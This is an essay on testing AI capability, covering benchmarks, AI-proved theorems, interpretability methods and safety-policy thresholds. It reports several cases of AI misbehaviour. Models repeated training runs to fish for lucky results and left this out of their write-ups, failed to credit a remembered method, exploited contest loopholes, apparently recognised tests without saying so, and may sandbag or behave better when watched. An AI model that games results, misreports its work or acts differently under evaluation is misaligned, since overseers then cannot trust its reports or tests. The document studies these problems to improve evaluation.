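Whether Astra learns more efficiently than people depends on whether we count actions or dollars. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. But Astra's cheapest near-perfect run cost as much as the basic fee for roughly 150 human sessions. ARC Prize paid each participant $115 for a 90-minute session, plus a bonus for each game completed, and most people attempted about nine games.

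The games are also short and have fixed goals. Epoch AI has built a longer test around an obscure game, *Earthborne Rangers*, to see whether a system improves as it plays. It wanted a game that models were unlikely to know from training and that required both strategy and tactics over a long period.

### A job chosen by a judge

The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a test closer to ordinary work in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A judge designs a task lasting several days for either a machine or a skilled professional. Both get a computer with internet access and programs such as a web browser and Zoom. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, have them take calls, and give them feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as well as the professional.

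Ng mainly objects to existing benchmarks because their questions are fixed in advance, so developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly. In his test, the judge can choose any job and reveals nothing beforehand. Callers also react to what the operator says, so a stored list of replies is hopeless for this job, though not for a game with fixed rules.

A job lasting several days is a rich test but only one sample. Suppose a system can do just a third of the jobs a judge might choose, while a truly general one can do them all. Passing one job triples the odds that a system has general rather than narrower ability, and passing five jobs chosen independently multiplies those odds by 243. Ng describes a single experience, and one successful week in a call centre wouldn't tell us much about a system's ability to plan an experiment.

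Internet access also raises the same problem as Shieber's machine that forwards its questions to a person, since a candidate with Zoom and a budget could hire someone to do the work. An employer might not mind, but a tester who wants to know what the system itself can do would have to monitor its connections.

### Problems nobody had solved

An unsolved problem has no known answer that a system could have stored. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square make four such pairs, while four points at the corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side make five. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

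Quanta Magazine reported that the model's argument used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that people substantially improved the result within weeks. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of this one, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

In October OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large sets of simple equations such as *x* − *y* = 3, where the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. If all the equations can be true together, they are easy to solve, because guessing one value determines the others connected to it. The conjecture says that if only 99% of them can be true together, finding values that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for doing so would also solve a vast range of problems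 that most experts think have no efficient solution.

Such proofs rely on codes, which write information with enough redundancy that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, said in messages published in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the standard ones. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof for Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step.

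Three researchers at MIT had meanwhile proved a weaker result with a new code of their own. They posted it on 14 September, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026), while OpenAI's manuscript is dated 23 September. This order is not good evidence that the model had read their paper, because the MIT team had rushed to publish after hearing rumours that OpenAI already had a proof. One of them, Dor Minzer, received the first message about it on 11 September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

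Block's imaginary table would contain both results, since it contains every sensible reply, but its programmers would have had to find them first, unless the table arose by accident. A table compiled from what people knew could not have held these answers, although someone may have solved a supposedly open problem with hardly anybody noticing. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A commenter on Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, suggested that a person might have proved it months earlier. A tester can investigate such a claim for any one result, but it is much harder to believe that unnoticed human proofs explain hundreds of new results at once.

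### Are search and recombination enough?

The models can't have found their answers by blindly trying huge numbers of possibilities, as a sceptic who accepts that the answers were new might suggest. At one bit per character, the rate Shieber used for English, a single page of 3,000 characters has about 10⁹⁰⁰ plausible versions. Any successful search must therefore ignore nearly all of them, which requires some way of picking out the ones worth trying, and in mathematics that ability is much of what people call insight.

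But guided search can use a great deal of brute force, and outsiders don't know how many attempts the internal models made, so Chollet's question of efficiency remains open. Companies can also publish their successes without their failures, a large-scale version of Shieber's "cooked demo". OpenAI's October release contained 372 results but no proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. In Aaronson (2026), *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, the conjecture's co-author assumed that OpenAI must have tried it, and wondered if it was so much harder than the rest. A start-up proved it the following month with an internal Claude model.

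Epoch AI has designed a benchmark that largely deals with this problem. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes a list of 68 significant problems that were open in August 2026. Systems must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The problems are stated in Lean, so testers can check a solution without having one of their own. Because the testers choose the problems beforehand, they also see every failure.

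Another objection is that the models only recombine ideas from their training data, and Moshkovitz's later description of the Unique Games proof gives this some support. After weeks of study with colleagues, she called the main innovation "Hadamard with a noise test", and the Hadamard code is a standard one. Her lecture explained how the new construction gets around the limitations that had stopped earlier proofs based on existing codes. Specialists had therefore known some of the ingredients for years without finding the combination. If that counts as recombination, so does much of the best human mathematics, and recombination is no longer a reason to deny that a system is intelligent.

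The sceptic argues more convincingly that great skill in mathematics does not amount to broad ability. On Epoch AI's capability indices, Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Those scores are only slightly uneven, and both subjects suit written problems with answers that a computer can check. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how staff tested models on their own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they use for people. Astra and Fable 5.1 did best, at 65%. Most definitions of AGI require a system to do well at nearly everything, even though a person who had proved the Unique Games Conjecture might also be a poor graphic designer.

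### Rediscovering a method the models had not seen

Epoch AI also tested whether models could do original research outside mathematics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of training language models that would beat SDPO, a strong method that humans had recently invented. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

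Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for time and excluded improvements from outside the task's scope. Even the 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 reached 2%, effectively no improvement. We would expect roughly this result if models could only recombine what they knew.

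The newer models Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably encountered SDPO in training, and Astra even searched the starting code for the method's name. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still didn't match the original. Fable 5 didn't match it either when the researchers gave it the paper. These models struggled to carry out an idea they already had, so the low scores of 15% and 2% don't reflect only a lack of new ideas.

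This was also a single invention, and machines did better in other experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. In another contest, Fable cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, though it also exploited loopholes in the rules.

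Agents did much worse when they had to decide what counted as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' human authors rejected both attempts. The agents had misjudged what was worth publishing and failed to abandon approaches that weren't working.

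A likely reason for the contrast is the quality of feedback. A model can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct and a stopwatch to check whether a program is faster. In Epoch AI's experiment, each measurement took a lot of resources and was partly random, so a useless method could look good by luck. Both Sol and Fable 5 exploited this by repeating nearly identical training runs. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well, but barely mentioned them in its final write-up. Sol's write-up omitted its own repeats.

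Owen and Bye discovered this by reading the transcripts of the models' work. Fable 5's write-up claimed an improvement, and Astra's didn't mention that its method came from SDPO. Someone who had seen only the submitted results could have mistaken Fable 5's luck for progress and thought that Astra had invented a method it had remembered.

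## What inspecting a model's internals shows about how it answers

Owen and Bye found the lucky runs and the remembered method by reading what the models wrote while they worked. But a model's written account of its work can be wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it got 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The researchers traced the activity inside the model that had produced the answer and found a different method. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them through a separate process.

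A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer does calculations on the lists and adds the results to them. Researchers call these numbers activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record and change all of them, which nobody can do with a living brain.

### Reading, changing and tracing activity

The simplest method is probing, in which researchers record a model's activations on many prompts and train a separate, very simple program to predict something from them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four models short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". For one model, Llama 3 8B, they trained a probe at each layer to pick the right answer from 1,000 possible numbers. Only the probes from about the middle layer onward were accurate, so the model seems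 to work out its answer in the second half of its layers.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. You could work out the time of day from the shadows in a bank, but the lock on the vault doesn't depend on them. To find out what a model uses, researchers change something and see whether the answer changes. Nikankin and colleagues did this by activation patching:

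1. Run the model on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the model's answer moves from 158 towards 38.

They scored the effect as

*E* = ½ × [ (*P*′(38) − *P*(38)) / *P*(38) + (*P*(158) − *P*′(158)) / *P*′(158) ],

where *P* is the probability the model gives an answer normally and *P*′ is the probability after the replacement. If the probability of 38 rises from 1% to 3% and that of 158 falls from 80% to 40%, *E* is ½ × (2 + 1), or 1.5. A component that plays no part in the sum scores about zero.

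The components with large effects make up a circuit. To check the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages over many sums, which removes any information about the particular sum. The circuit alone kept 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, it needed about 200 neurons per layer, the small units that do much of a layer's calculation, or 1.5% of the total. But the researchers used only sums that the model got right, so the test doesn't show how the model produces wrong answers.

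Lindsey and colleagues traced whole chains of steps in how a model answers. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for parts of the model, made up of 30 million units called features. Many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features activated which others, then tested it by changing those features in the original model.

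In one test, the researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skipped Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of tampering as in the noughts and crosses game, where changing an earlier move affected the program's next move but not the table's. A table that stores the answer to the Dallas question has no Texas step to tamper with, so in this respect Haiku works more like the program than like Block's table.

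### Looking up sums or working them out?

Nikankin and colleagues investigated whether models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or from memory. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules of thumb. For example, one neuron became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range slightly more likely.

Several rules together can produce an answer that no single rule could. Suppose one neuron favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours numbers from 140 to 165. The only number all three favour is 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. The same rules already explained most of the models' correct answers early in training, so the models don't seem to have memorised sums first and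 developed the rules later.

Haiku's method for 36 + 59 also combines rough and exact information. One path estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up the sum's last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

So Haiku both looks things up and works things out, and its table is small. A full table for adding two numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries, whereas a table of last digits needs only 100. The estimate only has to be within about five of the true answer. If the estimate were further off, we would expect Haiku's answer to be wrong by exactly ten, an odd mistake for a system that had memorised the sum.

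The small table also helps where a stored answer to "36 + 59" would not. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in tables of astronomical measurements and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the citation's year of publication, the model had in effect to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and it predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

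Other studies describe addition in geometric terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of helix and appear to add them much as you would turn the hand of a clock. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported that a model answers questions about months by adding on several circles in parallel. If a question requires adding 6 and 8, the model does these smaller sums:

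| Numbers on the circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Goodfire then moved the model's activations along all the circles at once to check that the model uses the circles and doesn't merely contain them. These three circles can't distinguish 14 from 4, so the model must get the approximate size from somewhere else, as Haiku does. It isn't clear whether rules of thumb, helices and circles are different methods or different descriptions of similar ones. Nikankin and colleagues think repeating patterns like these are only part of a more complex mechanism.

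If researchers know a model's method, they can predict its mistakes. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models look only one digit ahead when deciding what to carry. The models write answers from left to right, so they have to work out carries before reaching the digits that cause them. In 345 + 256, the hundreds digit depends on whether the tens carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the units, which are two digits ahead of the hundreds and further than the models look.

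With random digits, this kind of uncertainty affects the hundreds digit in 10% of sums of two three-digit numbers, 20% of sums of three numbers and 30% of sums of four. The heuristic therefore works fairly well for two numbers and worse for more. A tester who tried only pairs would have overestimated the model, but one who knew about the heuristic would have known which sums to try next.

Most of the models in these studies are small or old, and the studies examine arithmetic that a model does without writing out the steps. Current models write out long chains of reasoning and prove major theorems. The arithmetic studies show the kind of thing researchers can learn by inspecting a model, but they don't show how GPT-6 Astra solves a research problem.

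### Removing what a model has memorised

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorised material from general processing across a whole model. Their method uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises when you change the model's parameters slightly in a given direction, meaning in a particular combination.

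A direction that helps the model recite one passage has high curvature for that passage but hardly affects any other. Suppose its curvature is 100 for one passage in a thousand and zero for the rest. Its average is then 0.1, while a direction that the model uses for every passage, with a curvature of only 1 each time, has an average of 1. Ranking directions by average curvature should therefore put those used for general processing near the top and those used for recitation near the bottom.

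Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion parameters and public training data. They gave it the first 64 tokens of passages from that data and checked whether it could recite the next 48. In one layer, the bottom half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. When the researchers removed directions near the bottom, the model recited far less. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it could still find facts in a text it was given. It did about as well as before on logical reasoning, and better on some tasks.

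Merullo and colleagues say only that arithmetic relies on narrow, specialised directions, whether or not the model has seen a particular sum, so their finding doesn't show that the model memorised its sums. Low average curvature suggests that the model rarely needs a direction, but a general rule can also be rarely needed. The rule for leap years, for example, covers every year but matters in very few texts. Arithmetic may also be easier to disrupt because a slightly inaccurate calculation gives a wrong answer, whereas slightly inaccurate reasoning may still lead to the right one. However, the tasks that had used the removed directions most also suffered most, which suggests that fragility isn't the whole explanation.

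### Accurate orbits from the wrong laws

Chen and colleagues credited language models with a model of the world because the language models can work out what would happen in other circumstances. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) devised a stricter test, based on what a system learns from a little new data. They trained a neural network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict orbits in systems outside its training data. Then they trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet.

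A network that had discovered Newton's laws should have learned this easily, but this network's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the predictions. The formula made no sense, and it changed depending on which solar systems they used.

They tested other networks on the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. In outline, the test works like this:

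1. Label each board position 0 or 1 at random.
2. Train the network on a few labelled sequences of moves, then ask it to label others.
3. Repeat this many times with new random labels.
4. Measure how often it gives two sequences the same label when they lead to the same position, and different labels when they lead to different positions.

The test needs both measurements because a network that always answered 0 would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. The Othello networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. They had learned what they needed to predict the next move but did not generalise from the board itself.

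The result about Newton is less damaging than it sounds, because Kepler predicted the planets' orbits accurately without Newton's concept of force and would have failed this test too. But Kepler's laws were the same for every planet, whereas the network behaved as if gravity followed different laws in different solar systems. This inconsistency is better evidence that the network relied on a patchwork of shortcuts. The network was also trained only on orbits, so the result doesn't show what a language model trained on physics textbooks would do.

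Vafa and colleagues studied their networks' processing by watching how the networks generalised, without looking inside them. They thought large models were too hard to interpret, and pointed out that if a probe can read several variables from a model's activations, it can't show which one the model uses.

### Which processes count as understanding?

Even if researchers traced every step a model takes, they would still have to decide whether those steps amounted to intelligence, and Block never explained the "richness" he thought his table lacked. Two people could agree about every feature involved in Haiku's addition, yet one could call it understanding and the other a bag of tricks.

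In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) accept that findings about mechanisms settle little without a theory of understanding, and offer one. They assume that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. On this view, a model could have three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before.

| Kind of understanding | What researchers should find inside | Example |
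|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature that responds to many descriptions of the same thing | A Golden Gate Bridge feature that responds to text in several languages and to pictures |
| State of the world | Connections between features that represent facts and keep up with changes | A link between Michael Jordan and basketball |
| Principled | A compact circuit that replaces many memorised facts | A general method for a type of sum |

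For the first kind, Beckmann and Queloz require evidence that the model uses the feature. Researchers at Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its usual maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

Evidence for the third kind comes partly from "grokking", in which a network that has only memorised its training examples for a long time suddenly begins to do well on new ones. Measures of the network's internal complexity usually fall at that point, as if a compact rule were replacing a long list. Block's table never makes that change, so Beckmann and Queloz see grokking as evidence against the view that language models merely approximate the table.

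Their theory is reasonable, but others could reject it. A philosopher who thinks understanding requires consciousness could accept all the evidence about features and still deny that any model understands anything. McDermott could object that such features aren't necessary, because he thinks an unrolled table might be intelligent even though it would contain none of them.

Chen and colleagues pointed out that we credit people with understanding even though philosophers have not agreed on a theory of it. The lack of an agreed theory therefore doesn't by itself rule out certification by inspection.

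Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, try to avoid this problem by asking what people need the concept of understanding for. In their example, a doctor has to decide whether to trust a model's surprising diagnosis. Even if the model scored 95% on a medical benchmark, it may have used shortcuts that fail in unusual cases. The doctor could look up how it did in similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which she is trying to identify. She needs to know whether the model's method will work for this patient.

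A model may use many methods at once. Queloz and Beckmann compare it to a jury whose members are replaced every day, with each new set reading the earlier notes and adding its own. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury gives a single verdict. A model may likewise answer correctly using only poor methods, or answer wrongly because poor methods outweighed a good one. Queloz and Beckmann therefore hold that a model understands something if it has sound circuits for it, reliably uses them in the right cases, and those circuits control the answer.

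Queloz and Beckmann admit that human minds are arguably divided too. Psychologists have long distinguished fast, intuitive thinking from slow, careful thinking. But Queloz and Beckmann reply that people's abilities are correlated closely enough for one to be a good guide to another. Someone who can explain how an engine works can usually also say what will happen if you remove a part, but it is much riskier to infer the second ability from the first in a language model.

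Their account makes inspection useful even to someone who defines intelligence by performance. A circuit is sound if it gives right answers across a wide range of cases, including untested ones, so evidence about circuits is also evidence about performance. The optimist and the sceptic described earlier disagreed about whether a model had a general method or shortcuts, because both would produce the same score. If researchers traced the method and found that it ignored the units digit, they could agree on where it would fail without agreeing on what intelligence is. Block's objection would still matter for a system that, like his table, always answered correctly. But any real system will make mistakes, and knowing how it works helps to predict them.

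### How much of a model researchers can explain

Inspection can also mislead. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain that seemed to respond. A scanner measures so many locations that some will appear active by chance. If each of 10,000 locations has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there will be about 100 false alarms.

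In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that interpretability methods can also mislead. Probing and other common methods, including some that change a model's activations, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Several different explanations may also fit the same evidence equally well. They therefore want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain they are. An inspector whose analysis suggests that a model understands medicine could start by running the same analysis on an untrained copy. If the result is the same, something is wrong with the method.

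Even good methods explain only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, including the addition and the capital of Texas. Even in these cases, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. These cases show that Haiku sometimes reasons in steps, but not how often.

Newer tools give researchers a quicker but less detailed view of larger models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model apparently recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so.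 The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they call the work preliminary.

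Some researchers think models are easier to understand than they seemed. In 2023 an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in a more recent model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one function. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is only a start, because it doesn't show how the neurons together produce an answer.

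Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work. Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this had proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

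One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Owen and Bye could catch Fable 5 fishing for good results because it wrote down what it was doing. If a later model did the same thing without writing it down, an inspector would have to find the evidence in its activations, using tools that can't yet explain most of what activations contain.

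## What safety policies need to know about an ability

AI companies already have to make decisions about models they can only partly explain. Many of these decisions depend on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company's policy or a law requires extra safeguards or a halt. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if a model was about to reach a new level of ability and adequate safeguards weren't ready. Policies like this have since become a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

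The thresholds describe what a model can do or help people do, and none of them requires it to think. Policymakers can therefore ignore much of the dispute about Block's table. But they still have to infer what a model could do from what it did in a test, and some of those inferences are much more reliable than others.

### Thresholds in company policies and the EU Code

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could create "unprecedented new pathways". Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not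 release a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also requires safeguards during development if the capability is Critical.

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity.

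Google DeepMind has a similar document, the Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories define their own risk tiers and test their models for dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control.

| Policy | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them | Tests and the company's own risk analysis |
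| Anthropic: new weapons of this kind | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that they require | Same |
| Anthropic: AI research | Models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Tests, staff judgement and the measured rate of progress |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Tests and expert assessment |
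| Google DeepMind: AI research (2025) | The model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost, or has already sped up progress substantially | Early-warning tests |
| EU Code (2025) | Tiers set by each company, based on ability | Tests and other information about risk |

These rules rely on judgement rather than a fixed pass mark. Anthropic admits that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one.

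### A stored recipe can be as dangerous as an original one

Someone who follows working instructions for a weapon gets the same weapon whether the machine copied the instructions or worked out the chemistry, so psychologism doesn't matter here. Anthropic's phrase "functionally substitute" fits this case because it applies to a model that can do the expert's job, whether or not the model understands chemistry.

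The size argument isn't reassuring either. It shows that a system can't store every possible conversation, but a dangerous recipe might take up only a few pages, so a system could store one.

A model that recites an answer from its training data gets undeserved credit for general intelligence. But a weapons policy is meant to stop a model from giving out a working recipe, even a memorised one. Contamination could still lead a tester to overestimate the danger if the model had memorised answers to a published biology quiz but could not help anyone in a laboratory.

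One solution is to test people who are using the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes threat simulations in which novices attempt a safe imitation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. If 4 out of 40 succeed without it and 14 out of 40 with it, the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 35%. With groups this small, the true increase could plausibly be from about 8 to 42 percentage points. The increase doesn't depend on whether the model reasoned or looked things up.

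Such comparisons need a fixed baseline. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing what a team could do with the model to what the team could have done with only the best models of 2023. If testers compared each model only with the one before, many small increases could add up to a large one that no test had detected.

The wording of a threshold can also matter more than any test result. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant people. The company says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new "functionally substitute" standard. Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold to track the danger more closely. Mowshowitz thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about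 ignoring the other ways a model could help. Looking inside the model wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about which kinds of help are dangerous enough to count.

A stored recipe covers only weapons that somebody already knows how to make. To judge whether a model could help design a new one, testers have to rely on safer tasks that seem to need similar skills. How the model does those tasks is useful evidence, even though it makes no difference to the harm a weapon would do.

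### Why failing a test proves less than passing it

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on its latest tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, after gathering more evidence, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to do so.

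Testers only need to find conditions in which a model reliably succeeds to show that it has an ability, but to show that it lacks the ability, they need reason to believe that it would fail with any prompt, tool or extra training that an attacker might use. Block distinguished what a system is disposed to do from what it has the capacity to do. A test reveals the model's disposition in the tester's set-up, but a policy on dangerous abilities is about capacity.

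Elicitation means finding the set-up in which a model does its best, and testers often fail to find it. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. But elicitation can make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol improved nearly fivefold on ARC-AGI-3 when it was run with different software.

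Repeated attempts can turn a rare success into a dependable one. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and 99.4% in 100. Repetition helps an attacker who can easily see which attempt worked, but it helps much less with a weapon, because each attempt takes time, money and materials.

A model's failure on every trial may be only weak evidence that it lacks an ability. If a model fails all 50 trials, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who could try 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

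The most convincing way to show that a model lacks an ability is to find something easier that it can't do. If it can't fix a simple bug, it is unlikely to be able to carry out a complex attack on a well-protected network. But *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that suitable tests are running out. Developers built harder evaluations to show that their models were below dangerous thresholds, but models have been mastering such tests too quickly for the tests to stay useful. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

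*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to preserve comparisons over time by putting models and tests on a single scale. In models of this kind, a system's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *α* controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The following example shows how one system with a capability of 150 and another with 170 would do if *α* were 0.1:

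| Test difficulty | System at 150 | System at 170 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 160 | 27% | 73% |

On 200 questions from the easier test, the two systems would differ by about one wrong answer, so the scale is useful only while people keep writing harder tests.

Mastering an easy test removes one reason to think a model lacks a dangerous ability, but it doesn't prove the model has it. A policy therefore has to specify what happens when nobody knows whether the model has the ability. In August, OpenAI treated its inability to rule out a Critical capability as significant in itself, whereas Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met "if we determine" that either of its conditions holds. When the evidence is unclear, these approaches can lead to opposite decisions about equally capable models.

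### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks it is still developing evaluations for. Similarly, a model may behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often remarked that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, so the tests had made it look somewhat better behaved than it was.

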